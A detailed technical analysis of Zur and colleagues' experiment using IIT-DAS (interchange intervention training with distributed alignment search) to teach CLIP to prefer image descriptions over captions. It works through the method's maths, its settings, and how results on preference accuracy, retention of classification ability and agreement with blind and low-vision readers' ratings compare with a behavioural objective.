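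Another candidate is weight averaging, which the researchers used for all their reported results. The final model is an average of the weights at every training step, with the beginning and end counting most. The pattern is symmetric, so if the weights moved in a straight line at a constant speed, the average would be the midpoint between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, the same as weight interpolation with a = 0.5. Real training is less regular, but the averaged model should still be closer to the pretrained model than the last checkpoint is.

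Averaging isn't the whole explanation either. The researchers also tried an exponential moving average, in which recent weights count most and the pretrained ones fade away. After training on Food101, the accuracies on SUN397's scenes were as follows:

| Scenes and type of average | KTO | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, symmetric | 62.37 | 62.67 | 61.87 |
| Clean, exponential | 61.76 | 61.85 | 62.26 |
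| Altered, symmetric | 60.18 | 59.22 | 55.56 |
| Altered, exponential | 59.20 | 58.22 | 54.08 |

Pretrained CLIP scored 61.00 on the clean scenes and 35.33 on the altered ones. All six models did slightly better than CLIP on the clean scenes, whichever average they used. The comparison does not include a model that uses no averaging.

The task probably made retention easier. In the misleading-words data, the preferred text is the correct class label, so every training example is also practice in naming objects, which the clean tests measure. Learning to ignore irrelevant writing may even help with ordinary pictures. Training on Concadia offers no such practice, since both texts are acceptable and neither is a class label. A 98% average recovery on misleading words is therefore a poor guide to what DPO or KTO would preserve when CLIP learns to prefer descriptions. Testing this would require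 training on Concadia with and without the reference model, keeping the penalty and the averaging the same, and comparing the transfer scores at equal preference accuracy over several seeds.

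## How IIT-DAS confines a preference to part of the model

A reference model or a KL penalty limits how far a model's outputs move, but it doesn't control where inside the model the change happens. Zur and colleagues tried to control that too with IIT-DAS, their alternative to the behavioural objective. It trains CLIP so that one part of its internal activations represents whether a text is a description or a caption, and so that changing only that part changes the score. If the preference stayed in that part, the rest of the model could still recognise dogs and dishes as before.

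The name IIT-DAS combines interchange intervention training (IIT) and distributed alignment search (DAS). In practice, the method confines the preference fairly loosely, because the chosen part takes up half of a layer's dimensions and the method doesn't prevent the other half from changing during training.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a network computes for an input. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with the values they have on another input, the source. The later layers compute their results from this mixture, and the researcher checks how the output changes. Many researchers call this activation patching.

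*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for such experiments and gives an example with the language model GPT-2. The base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is". If a set of activations carries the country, copying it from the source run into the base run should make the model continue with "Rome", although the text still mentions Spain. If the answer doesn't change, the model doesn't rely on those activations for the country.

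A linear probe can't establish this, because it only shows that the activations contain the information. The same researchers compared the two approaches on Pythia-6.9B, another language model, using sentences such as "John walked because he" and "Sarah walked because she". A probe could identify the gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and word position. Swaps along a single learned direction indicated that the information affected the pronoun in far fewer places.

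### Training a network to match a causal model

Interchange interventions began as a way to study finished networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned them into a training method, IIT. The researcher first writes down a causal model, which is a small program that states which quantities determine which others. Next, the researcher pairs an intermediate quantity in that program with a set of activations in the network. Training then makes the same swap in both, and the causal model's output serves as the right answer for the network:

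L = Σ Loss(C(b ← s), N(b ← s))

The sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. C(b ← s) is the causal model's output for b when the chosen quantity comes from s, and N(b ← s) is the network's output after the matching swap.

Their smallest example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer "true" only if both are 1. The causal model has two intermediate quantities, which just store the first and the second input. The network has two neurons to match them:

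first neuron = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

second neuron = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network outputs "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so it is correct on all four possible inputs.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying the first neuron corresponds to changing the first stored input in the causal model to 1. The second is still 1, so the causal model answers "true". In the network, the neurons' values are now 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it answers "false". The two answers differ in six of the 32 possible swaps. The share of swaps in which they match, here 81.25%, is called interchange intervention accuracy. A single training step on one of the failed swaps changed the weights enough to correct all six without changing the network's ordinary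 answers.

Two networks can give identical answers but be organised differently inside, and a loss computed only from their answers is the same for both. If the IIT loss is zero for every pair of inputs, aligned swaps have the same effect in the network and in the causal model, so the causal model correctly describes how the network gets its answers.

Geiger and colleagues also trained larger networks. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 7, 8 or 9, for instance, the answer is the bottom-right digit. Copying the activations for an 8 into the network while it processes a grid with a 2 in the top left should therefore change its answer from the top-right digit to the bottom-right one. On this task and two language tasks, IIT did better than data augmentation and multi-task training based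 on the same causal models.

The gradient of the IIT loss flows back from the output to the point of the swap, where it splits between the source run and the base run. This trains the later layers to use the chosen activations as the causal model requires, and the earlier layers to compute what those activations should contain.

### Finding the directions that carry a concept

With IIT alone, the researcher has to decide in advance which neurons should carry the concept. This is awkward in a pretrained network because a concept may be spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes. DAS, which several of the same researchers introduced in 2023, learns where to make the swap. It multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the coordinate axes without changing lengths or angles. Then it replaces the first few new coordinates with those from the source and rotates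 the result back. The replaced coordinates make up the concept subspace. Training adjusts the matrix until swaps in this subspace have the effect that the causal model predicts.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 2), and the concept direction is (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two neurons. The remaining direction, at right angles to it, is (1, −1)/√2. The coordinate along each direction is the dot product with the activation:

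| Activation | Neuron values | Along the concept direction | At right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Source | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Base after the swap | (2.5, 0.5) | 2.12 | 1.41 |

The swap changes both neurons but only one of the two rotated coordinates. Copying the first neuron's value instead would have given (1, 1) and changed both rotated coordinates.

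The calculation works in the same way for any number of dimensions. If h_b and h_s are the two activations and P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace, the activation after the swap is

h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

In the example, h_s − h_b is (−2, 1), and its projection onto the concept direction is (−0.5, −0.5).

DAS is usually used to analyze a network, so it keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only the rotation. IIT-DAS trains the rotation and the network together. Pretrained CLIP gives descriptions and captions about equal scores on average, so it may have no subspace whose contents consistently raise a description's score, and the weights would have to change to create one.

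### The causal model and the two losses

Zur and colleagues' causal model has three variables: the input, the text's purpose, and the score. The input is an image with a text. It determines the purpose, which is either "describe" or "caption" according to the text's label in Concadia. The purpose affects the score, and the only condition on the score is that every image's description scores higher than its caption.

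This is less specific than the causal model for the handwritten digits, where each swap has one right answer. Nothing in it fixes how high a score should be, so the training can only use the order of two scores. Write s(x, c ← d) for the score of image x with caption c when the concept subspace takes its values from description d. The first loss is lower the more this swap raises the caption's score:

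L₁ = CE([s(x, c), s(x, c ← d)], [0, 1]) = log(1 + e^(s(x, c) − s(x, c ← d)))

The second is lower the more the opposite swap reduces the description's score:

L₂ = CE([s(x, d), s(x, d ← c)], [1, 0]) = log(1 + e^(s(x, d ← c) − s(x, d)))

For example, if a caption has a scaled score of 31 and the swap lowers it to 30, L₁ is 1.31. If training makes the swap raise the score to 33 instead, L₁ falls to 0.13.

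Neither loss compares the caption with the description directly, and a model can satisfy both while still ranking the two texts in the wrong order. Take (3, 1) from the earlier example as the caption's activation and (1, 2) as the description's. Suppose the later layers compute the score as the first neuron minus twice the second:

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | (3, 1) | 1 |
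| Caption with the description's subspace | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Description | (1, 2) | −3 |
| Description with the caption's subspace | (1.5, 2.5) | −3.5 |

Both swaps have the right effect, but the caption still scores 4 points more than the description because the subspace favours the description by 0.5 points, while everything outside it favours the caption by 4.5.

Further training would increase the subspace's effect, but the gradient shrinks as the effect grows. Once the subspace favours the description by 4.5 points, the two texts score equally, and the weight on each loss's gradient has fallen to 0.011, whereas the behavioural objective's would still be 0.5. IIT-DAS should therefore be less able to reverse pairs whose content strongly favours the caption, which fits the somewhat lower preference accuracy that Zur and colleagues measured for it.

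They also tried adding the direct comparison back in, with a joint loss:

L = α × L_IIT + (1 − α) × L_behavioural

This α is separate from the weight in their selection score. They tested values from 0.2 to 0.8 and found no overall improvement on the two separate objectives.

### One training step and its settings

With LoRA, a training step of IIT-DAS goes as follows:

1. Take an image, a caption and a description, and compute both texts' scores in the usual way. Keep the activation that each text produces at the chosen layer.
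2. Multiply both activations by the rotation matrix.
3. Replace the caption's first 256 coordinates with the description's, and rotate back. Do the same in the other direction for the description.
4. Run the remaining layers on the two mixed activations and compute the two new scores.
5. Compute L₁ and L₂ from the four scores.
6. Send the gradients back through the swaps and through both texts' runs, and update the LoRA matrices and the rotation matrix.

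The activation at step 1 already includes the LoRA correction, so the rotation adapts to the model as it changes. In full fine-tuning, step 6 updates all of CLIP's weights instead of the LoRA matrices. After training, the model scores an image and a text exactly as CLIP does, without the swap or the rotation. The rotation is then useful only for inspecting the subspace.

Zur and colleagues searched for the layer, the subspace size and the learning rate with full fine-tuning, and then for the LoRA rank:

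| Setting | Values tried | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 6, 8, 10 | 10 |
| Dimensions of the subspace | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 256 |
| Learning rate | three values from 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 128 |

Each chosen value is the largest one tried. As with the behavioural objective, the search considered only preference accuracy, not how well the subspace confines the preference. A larger subspace copies more of the description into the caption, and a higher rank gives the weights more freedom, so it isn't surprising that both helped the model learn the preference. But such a search tends to choose the loosest confinement available. Someone who cared mainly about preserving old abilities might accept slightly lower accuracy to use a subspace of 32 dimensions.

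The researchers used the same batch size and applied LoRA to the same weights as for the behavioural objective, but the learning rate was 20 times higher. They trained on 100,000 sampled triplets of an image, a caption and a description. A run took about six hours on one graphics processor, compared with three for the behavioural objective.

### Which encoder holds the subspace

Zur and colleagues don't say whether "layer 10" is in CLIP's text encoder or its image encoder. The two are separate transformers, as AdapterHub's documentation page *CLIP* explains, and each has 12 layers in ViT-B/32, so layer 10 could be in either. But their method would only make sense in the text encoder.

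Because CLIP compares the two encoders' outputs only at the end, the image encoder produces the same activations whether the accompanying text is a caption or a description. Swapping activations there would therefore change nothing. The two scores in each loss would always be equal, the loss would stay at log 2 (about 0.69), and the gradients would cancel.

Two other details also suggest that the subspace is in the text encoder. The paper gives the hidden dimension as 512, which is the width of ViT-B/32's text encoder, while the image encoder's width is 768. The researchers also trace how individual words affect the score through the subspace, and words can affect the subspace only if it is in the text encoder.

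They also don't specify the position of the swap. A transformer has a separate activation for every token (a word or a piece of one), and CLIP builds its text embedding from the activation of a marker at the end of the text. This end marker would be the natural place for a swap, because a caption and a description usually have different lengths and their words don't line up. But the layers after the swap could still use the activations of the caption's other tokens, including any signs of the caption's purpose in them.

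A late layer suits this concept because whether a text describes or comments depends on the whole text. By contrast, *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which uses IIT to teach language models the letters in each token, recommends placing the letters in early layers for tasks such as spelling correction, because the rest of the computation depends on them.

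### Why this might protect other abilities

Suppose the layers after the swap are linear, so that for a given image the score is a · h, where h is the text's activation at layer 10 and a is a fixed vector. The gap that the behavioural objective widens then has two parts:

s(x, d) − s(x, c) = a · P(h_d − h_c) + a · (I − P)(h_d − h_c)

I is the identity matrix, so I − P keeps whatever lies outside the subspace. Any difference between the two texts can help widen this gap, including the names that are more common in captions.

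In IIT-DAS, each comparison uses one text twice, with and without the swap. Everything outside the subspace at that layer is the same in both runs, so only the first part remains:

s(x, c ← d) − s(x, c) = s(x, d) − s(x, d ← c) = a · P(h_d − h_c)

If a weight change lowers the score of names through directions outside the subspace, it lowers both scores in the comparison equally, so the loss stays the same. Training can reduce the loss only by changing what the subspace contains or how strongly the later layers respond to it.

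Ideally, the subspace would contain only the text's purpose. Class texts such as "An image of a dog" and "An image of a cat" share a template and should have nearly the same values in the subspace, so a stronger response to it would hardly affect which label scores highest.

### Where the confinement is loose

The part outside the subspace stays fixed only between two runs in the same training step. The weights change from one step to the next, so the same text produces a different activation. LoRA trains attention weights before and after layer 10, and every class text also passes through these weights. A correction that writes "this is a description" into the subspace may therefore also change how the encoder represents a dog. The rotation also changes during training, so a direction that was outside the subspace early on may be inside it later.

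Neither loss penalises such side effects, whether they occur outside the subspace or on inputs unlike Concadia's. Huang and colleagues trained with one loss for the swaps and another for the ordinary task, so their models also trained on normal inputs. For CLIP, the equivalent would be to keep its original contrastive loss on image-text pairs. Another option would be a KL penalty on clean images, like the one Afzali and colleagues used for misleading words. Either could be added to IIT-DAS without changing the swaps.

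Training also changes the image encoder, which has no concept subspace. L₁ depends on how the swap changes the text embedding, and its gradient moves the image embedding in the direction of that change. If the swap changes most captions in a similar way, many image embeddings will move in roughly the same direction, including those of pictures unrelated to the preference. This would do little harm if it changed an image's similarity to every class text by the same amount, but the method does not ensure this.

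CLIP's later layers aren't linear either, and because CLIP compares images and texts by cosine similarity, training can lower the loss by changing the embedding outside the subspace. Suppose a text embedding has a content component of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a purpose component of 1 for a description or −1 for a caption. If the image embedding has a coordinate of 0.1 along the purpose direction, switching from caption to description raises the cosine by 0.2/√(3² + 1), or 0.063. If the content component shrinks from 3 to 1, the same switch raises the cosine by 0.2/√(1² + 1), or 0.141. The loss falls because the text's content has become weaker relative to its purpose, but CLIP needs that content to recognise objects.

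#### Half of the layer

A subspace of 256 dimensions is half of the 512 that Zur and colleagues report for the model, which is large for a distinction with only two values. Wu and colleagues looked for gender along a single direction in a much larger model. Huang and colleagues also used 256 of 512 dimensions and reserved the rest for other features, but they needed to represent up to 16 letters, with 16 dimensions for each.

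IIT-DAS becomes more like the behavioural objective as the subspace grows. With all 512 dimensions, a swap would replace the caption's whole activation with the description's. If the swap covered everything the later layers use, s(x, c ← d) would equal s(x, d), and both losses would be the same as the behavioural objective. With 256 dimensions, the method is about halfway to the behavioural objective, because training starts with a randomly oriented subspace, which at that size contains on average half of any activation's squared length.

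A subspace this large can hold content as well as purpose. In the earlier banana example, only the description mentions a grocery store. If the subspace encodes "grocery store", copying its values from the description into the caption brings the text closer to the picture. This raises the score and lowers L₁ even if the model has learned nothing about purpose.

Whether training favours a subspace that carries purpose alone depends on how the researchers paired the texts. Their formulas use the caption and description of the same image, but they write that they drew the 100,000 triplets from 77,534 × 77,534 possible caption-description pairs, about six billion, which would include texts from different images. Pairing each caption only with its own description would give 77,534 triplets, fewer than they sampled. A description of an unrelated photograph would usually bring in the wrong content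 and lower the score, so training on such pairs would favour that kind of subspace.

The general IIT loss provides another safeguard by including pairs in which the base and the source have the same purpose. If both are descriptions, the causal model predicts that swapping the purpose changes nothing, so any change in the score would count as an error. Training on such pairs would discourage the model from using the subspace to store information about the objects in a picture. The two losses for CLIP, L₁ and L₂, lack this safeguard because they always use one caption and one description.

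Interchange intervention accuracy could show how well the preference was confined to the subspace. This would involve counting how often a swap moves the score in the right direction for pairs with different purposes, and measuring how much a swap moves the score for pairs with the same purpose, where it should not change. Zur and colleagues report neither figure. If a model did well on the first test and badly on the second, the subspace would affect the preference but also carry much of what CLIP uses to recognise images.

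## What the CLIP experiment shows about IIT-DAS

With LoRA, IIT-DAS preserved more of CLIP's classification ability than the behavioural objective did, but the model learned the preference for descriptions less well. Zur and colleagues call the two objectives comparable and say the choice depends on the user's priorities. Their results support this cautious conclusion, because most of the extra retention comes from one of the three transfer tasks, and the two objectives were also tested with different learning rates, LoRA ranks and training data.

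### Preference accuracy and retention

The results for the four fine-tuned models are as follows (all in percent, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs):

| Measure | Behavioural, full | IIT-DAS, full | Behavioural, LoRA | IIT-DAS, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 90.1 ± 0.73 | 88.9 ± 0.80 | 90.3 ± 0.72 | 86.6 ± 0.84 |
| Food101, F1 | 27.8 ± 24.96 | 35.1 ± 16.35 | 64.4 ± 8.32 | 73.6 ± 3.22 |
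| ImageNet, F1 | 14.6 ± 13.47 | 19.5 ± 6.77 | 42.2 ± 6.98 | 45.1 ± 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100, F1 | 30.9 ± 24.97 | 42.8 ± 9.85 | 55.6 ± 2.53 | 53.7 ± 3.80 |
| Transfer score | 38.0 | 50.6 | 84.5 | 89.3 |

Using LoRA improved the transfer score much more than changing the objective did. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA raised the score by about 46 points for the behavioural objective and 39 for IIT-DAS. Switching from the behavioural objective to IIT-DAS raised it by about 13 points under full fine-tuning and 5 under LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the IIT-DAS model still lost about half of its performance on the transfer tasks, so training the preference into a subspace was not enough on its own to protect the rest of the model.

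The two LoRA models differ most clearly in preference accuracy, where their intervals are far apart. IIT-DAS scores 3.7 points lower, which means it misorders about 360 more of Concadia's 9,691 test pairs. The transfer results are less certain because the intervals overlap on all three tasks. IIT-DAS leads by 9.2 points on Food101 and 2.9 on ImageNet but trails by 1.9 on CIFAR-100.

Two averages can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little. Zur and colleagues don't state how they calculated the intervals, and the significance of the Food101 difference depends on the method. The difference is significant in a standard test if they used the t distribution, which accounts for having only five runs (p is about 0.03), but not if they used the normal distribution (p is about 0.10).

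"What a Vision-Language Model Loses When It Is Fine-Tuned for One New Preference" notes that the IIT-DAS interval on Food101 includes pretrained CLIP's score of 76.4. But on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the pretrained scores of 53.6 and 61.5 are well above the intervals, so IIT-DAS clearly did some damage on those two datasets.

IIT-DAS with LoRA scores 4.8 points higher on transfer than the behavioural objective with LoRA but 3.7 points lower on preference accuracy, so which is better overall depends on how the two measures are weighted. The formula for choosing checkpoints gives preference accuracy a weight of 0.9, which yields 0.897 for the behavioural objective and 0.869 for IIT-DAS. IIT-DAS scores higher only if that weight is below about 0.56.

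The trade-off curves favour IIT-DAS less than the table does. Zur and colleagues put its best trade-off with LoRA at about 86% preference accuracy and an 82% transfer score, compared with 90% and 80% for the behavioural objective. IIT-DAS is therefore about two points better on transfer score but four points worse on preference accuracy. The table's averages imply transfer scores about 7 points higher than these for IIT-DAS and 4 points higher for the behavioural objective, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

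At about 85% preference accuracy, IIT-DAS retained more than the behavioural objective. This follows from the results for the joint objective, which trains on a weighted sum of both losses. At that accuracy, the joint objective had a higher transfer score than the behavioural objective. But at every level of preference accuracy, at least one of the two separate objectives did as well as the joint one or better, and at 85% that must have been IIT-DAS. The joint objective also reached about 90%, which IIT-DAS did not. Someone who needs 90% would therefore choose the behavioural objective, which did at least as well there as the joint one.

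### Steadier training is a separate claim

Zur and colleagues list a "more stable fine-tuning process" among their main findings. Stability is how much the results vary between runs, while retention is how high they are on average, so a method that ruined performance on Food101 in every run would still be very stable. But if a method collapses only in some runs, preventing the collapses would both raise the average and reduce the variation.

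The intervals are narrower with IIT-DAS in five of the six transfer comparisons. On CIFAR-100 with full fine-tuning, for example, the interval shrinks from ±24.97 to ±9.85. The exception is CIFAR-100 with LoRA, where it widens from ±2.53 to ±3.80. The intervals for preference accuracy are also slightly wider with IIT-DAS.

Five runs are too few to measure variation well. A standard test would find a significant difference in spread between two sets of five runs only if one interval were more than three times as wide as the other. The largest ratio in the table is 2.6, for Food101 with LoRA. The six comparisons are also not independent, since the same runs supply the scores on all three tasks. The pattern suggests that IIT-DAS makes training steadier, but ten or twenty runs per model would be a much better test.

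These intervals describe the checkpoint that Zur and colleagues selected from each run, so they don't show how smoothly the scores changed during training. The paper also doesn't report the worst result among the five runs, which a developer who plans to train only once would want to know.

### Ratings by blind, low-vision and sighted people

Higher preference accuracy is useful only if the resulting scores agree better with readers' judgements. To test this, Zur and colleagues used ratings that Kreiss and colleagues had collected from 16 blind or low-vision participants for 68 descriptions. Seven were totally blind, three were nearly blind, five could perceive only light, and one had low vision. Each description was rated by four participants on five-point scales, including its overall value and how well it let them imagine the picture.

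Zur and colleagues computed the correlation between these ratings and each model's scores. They report the results twice, once in the main results table and once in a table that also covers sighted people, and the two disagree:

| Model | Overall, main table | Overall, second table | Imaginability, main table | Imaginability, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
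| Behavioural, full | 0.29 ± 0.17 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.31 ± 0.19 | 0.26 ± 0.03 |
| Behavioural, LoRA | 0.36 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| IIT-DAS, full | 0.24 ± 0.14 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.17 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| IIT-DAS, LoRA | 0.19 ± 0.15 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.15 | 0.28 ± 0.10 |

The disagreement affects one of the paper's conclusions. Zur and colleagues write that models with higher preference accuracy agree better with blind and low-vision readers, and that the behavioural objective therefore does best. In the main table, the models rank in the same order on overall value as on preference accuracy. In the second table, IIT-DAS with full fine-tuning ties for first place on overall value and leads on imaginability. The revised version of the paper still includes both tables and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps they come from different checkpoints.

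All four fine-tuned models have higher average correlations than pretrained CLIP in both tables, so some improvement is likely. The improvement is least certain for IIT-DAS with LoRA, the model with the best retention. Its interval for overall value in the main table runs from 0.04 to 0.34, which includes the pretrained model's 0.08. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs. With 68 descriptions, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to differ significantly from zero, and this model's correlation for overall value is below that in both tables. Adding the article's text to CLIPScore had produced a correlation of 0.20 without fine-tuning.

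The test also includes only descriptions, not captions. Kreiss and colleagues collected all 68 texts by asking people to describe a picture for someone who can't see it. A higher correlation therefore means that the model is better at ranking good descriptions above poor ones, which training on Concadia didn't directly reward.

Length may account for part of the improvement. Blind and low-vision participants tended to prefer longer descriptions, and length alone explained 15.2% of the variance in their ratings, a correlation of about 0.39. None of the fine-tuned models had a correlation that high. Concadia's descriptions are also slightly longer than its captions, so a model could improve its preference accuracy by favouring longer texts. Zur and colleagues don't report correlations that control for length.

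The sighted participants' ratings didn't correlate with length, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. These 59 people rated the descriptions before and after seeing the picture. Before they saw it, the correlation between the models' scores and their ratings of overall value was −0.01 for pretrained CLIP and between 0.13 and 0.22 for the fine-tuned models. Afterwards, it was 0.14 for pretrained CLIP and between 0.22 and 0.26 for the fine-tuned models. IIT-DAS with LoRA had the lowest correlation of the four fine-tuned models both times.

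None of the models clearly improved at recognising irrelevant details. Among blind and low-vision participants, the correlation for this question was 0.09 before fine-tuning and between −0.01 and 0.07 afterwards. Zur and colleagues attribute this to the missing context, since whether a detail is relevant depends on the article. The version of CLIPScore that includes the article's text had a higher correlation on this question, 0.14.

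### Does the subspace represent the text's purpose?

Zur and colleagues looked for evidence of localisation with integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among the parts of its input. It compares the input x with a neutral baseline x'. The attribution of one input number is

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × the average of ∂s/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x' to x

For example, suppose the score is the product of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 3). Along the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient for the first number rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the number's change of 2 gives an attribution of 3. The second number's attribution is also 3, so the two add up to the score of 6. In a text, each token has many such numbers, and the token's attribution is the sum of their attributions.

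To see what a particular set of activations H contributes, one can keep only the part of the gradient that passes through H:

(∂s/∂H) × (∂H/∂xᵢ)

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used this technique on language models that rate restaurant reviews. They had trained the models with IIT to store judgements of food, service, noise and ambiance in separate activations. In their example, attributions through the noise activations highlight "loud", and those through the service activations highlight "friendly" and "waiter" but also, wrongly, "delicious".

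In CLIP trained with IIT-DAS, the name "Jimi Hendrix" raises the overall score of a text about a photograph of him because it matches the picture. But the name lowers the score through the subspace, as expected if the subspace represents purpose and names are more typical of captions. For two other pictures in the paper, the description gets a higher total score through the subspace than the caption does (5.77 versus −2.99 for some mushrooms, and −1.38 versus −9.15 for a block of flats).

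For a broader test, Zur and colleagues assumed that words typical of descriptions are easier to picture. They took 100 descriptions and 100 captions, which contained 420 different tokens. They then compared the tokens' attributions with existing human ratings of concreteness (whether a word refers to something perceptible) and imageability (whether it evokes a clear mental image). The correlations, for models trained with LoRA, were:

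| Model | Part of the gradient | Concreteness | Imageability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | All | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Pretrained CLIP | Through the site | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Behavioural | All | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.31 ± 0.08 |
| Behavioural | Through the site | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| Behavioural | Around the site | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| IIT-DAS | All | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.08 |
| IIT-DAS | Through the site | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.23 ± 0.03 |
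| IIT-DAS | Around the site | 0.10 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.09 |

In the IIT-DAS model, the correlations are clearly higher through the subspace than around it, but the behavioural model doesn't show this difference. This is good evidence that IIT-DAS changed where CLIP processes whatever makes concrete words matter. However, the two ratings correlate at 0.88 with each other, so they don't confirm this independently.

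The experiment is weaker evidence that the subspace represents purpose. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variance. Concrete words such as "guitar" are also the easiest for an image encoder to match to a picture, which may be why pretrained CLIP's attributions already had a correlation of 0.20 with concreteness. A subspace that carried visual content could produce the same result, and this one, with half of the layer's dimensions, is large enough to carry it. The Hendrix example supports the purpose interpretation better, because a visible match counts against the text in that case, but it is a single photograph.

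#### What swaps could add

Interchange interventions on new pairs would test the subspace more directly. Recent work on language models suggests that their result is hard to predict from the subspace's size. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a model for activations that carry a digit from one column to the next in addition. The subspaces it found took up 52% and 51% of the dimensions, about the same share as in the CLIP experiment. On 64 new pairs, swapping the activations in these subspaces produced the predicted answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. IIT-DAS would probably do better, because it trains the model's weights to make the swaps work, whereas that search left them frozen.

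Even a large effect needs careful interpretation, because swapping a subspace can have a greater effect than swapping the whole activation if the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with two neurons, swapping the subspace raised the caption's score by 0.5, but swapping the whole activation would have lowered it by 4. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that the training objective can inflate such effects. Across fourteen models, DAS trained with cross-entropy, which IIT-DAS also uses, produced effects far above a reference value computed without training. Changing only the objective to a squared error from that value brought the effects close to it.

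A useful swap test also has to include the original model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained GPT-2 to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller set of components. One swap produced the predicted answer 93.0% of the time in the trained model, 73.5% in a version with frozen weights and 64.5% in the unmodified model, so the training made a difference. Another swap succeeded 99.5% of the time in both the trained and the unmodified model. Without the unmodified model for comparison, that result would have looked like strong support for the method.

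### Other differences between the two objectives

The two sets of runs differed in more than their objective. IIT-DAS also had a much higher learning rate, twice the LoRA rank and 100,000 training examples instead of 77,534. Zur and colleagues tuned each objective separately, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the best preference accuracy each can reach, but it makes the cause of any difference in retention hard to identify. The lowest learning rate they tried for IIT-DAS was twice the one they chose for the behavioural objective.

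IIT-DAS's higher learning rate could have helped or hurt it in the comparison. Both objectives used the Adam optimiser, which roughly evens out the size of the gradients, so a rate 20 times higher lets the weights move about 20 times as far per step. Higher rates reduced retention in Xia's experiments, so IIT-DAS may have done well despite its rate. But CLIP's transfer scores seemed to recover with longer LoRA training, and the higher rate may have taken IIT-DAS further through that recovery in the same number of epochs.

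IIT-DAS's better retention could also come partly from more varied training data. If the 100,000 triplets include descriptions of other pictures, as the paper's count of possible pairs implies, IIT-DAS trained on combinations that the behavioural objective never used. Training IIT-DAS only on matching pairs would settle this.

The choice of checkpoints depended partly on the transfer tasks, but this probably matters less. Such a selection favours the method whose scores fluctuate more, which seems to be the behavioural objective. This is another reason to repeat the comparison on tasks that were not used to choose the checkpoints.

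### Comparisons the experiment leaves out

A developer willing to accept 86.6% preference accuracy could interpolate between the behavioural model's weights and pretrained CLIP's, which is much simpler than using IIT-DAS. Interpolation would probably lower preference accuracy and raise the transfer score, much as it did for Oh and colleagues after hard-negative training. Zur and colleagues didn't test whether it can raise the transfer score by 4.8 points for a loss of 3.7 points of preference accuracy. If it can, IIT-DAS has no advantage in retention.

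They also didn't compare IIT-DAS with a KL penalty or with replay, which means mixing old kinds of examples, such as ordinary image-text pairs, into the new training data. Both act directly on the abilities that a developer wants to keep, and IIT-DAS could also be combined with them. Wu and colleagues did something similar in an earlier use of interchange training, adding a loss that makes the new model reproduce the original model's outputs on ordinary reviews. They also allowed pairs for which the swap should change nothing, a safeguard that the CLIP losses lack. With counterfactual reviews written by people, the models kept their accuracy at rating reviews. The language model BERT's F1 score, for instance, was 0.70 before and 0.69 after. The models had trained on this task, so the result doesn't show what would happen to unrelated abilities.

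A random subspace would be the most informative control for the idea behind IIT-DAS. The researchers could fix the rotation at its random starting value and train only CLIP's weights with the same two losses. The weights might adapt to a random half of the layer as well as they do to the learned half. If retention stayed the same, the search for the right directions would be unnecessary. The comparison would be fair only if the random subspace got as much training as the learned one. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) similarly argues that one should judge a location in a language model by the best edit that training can find there.

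A related control would train a model with plain IIT, which swaps fixed neurons instead of learned directions. An earlier version of the CLIP paper mentions that attributions in a model trained this way also localised to the chosen site, but it gives no separate figures, and the revised version drops the remark.

### One model, one dataset

Zur and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and warn that one model and one dataset don't justify general conclusions about using IIT-DAS to update pretrained models. ViT-B/32 is a small model by current standards, and the preference for descriptions has unusually many paired examples. IIT-DAS would have much less training data for a preference with few such pairs.

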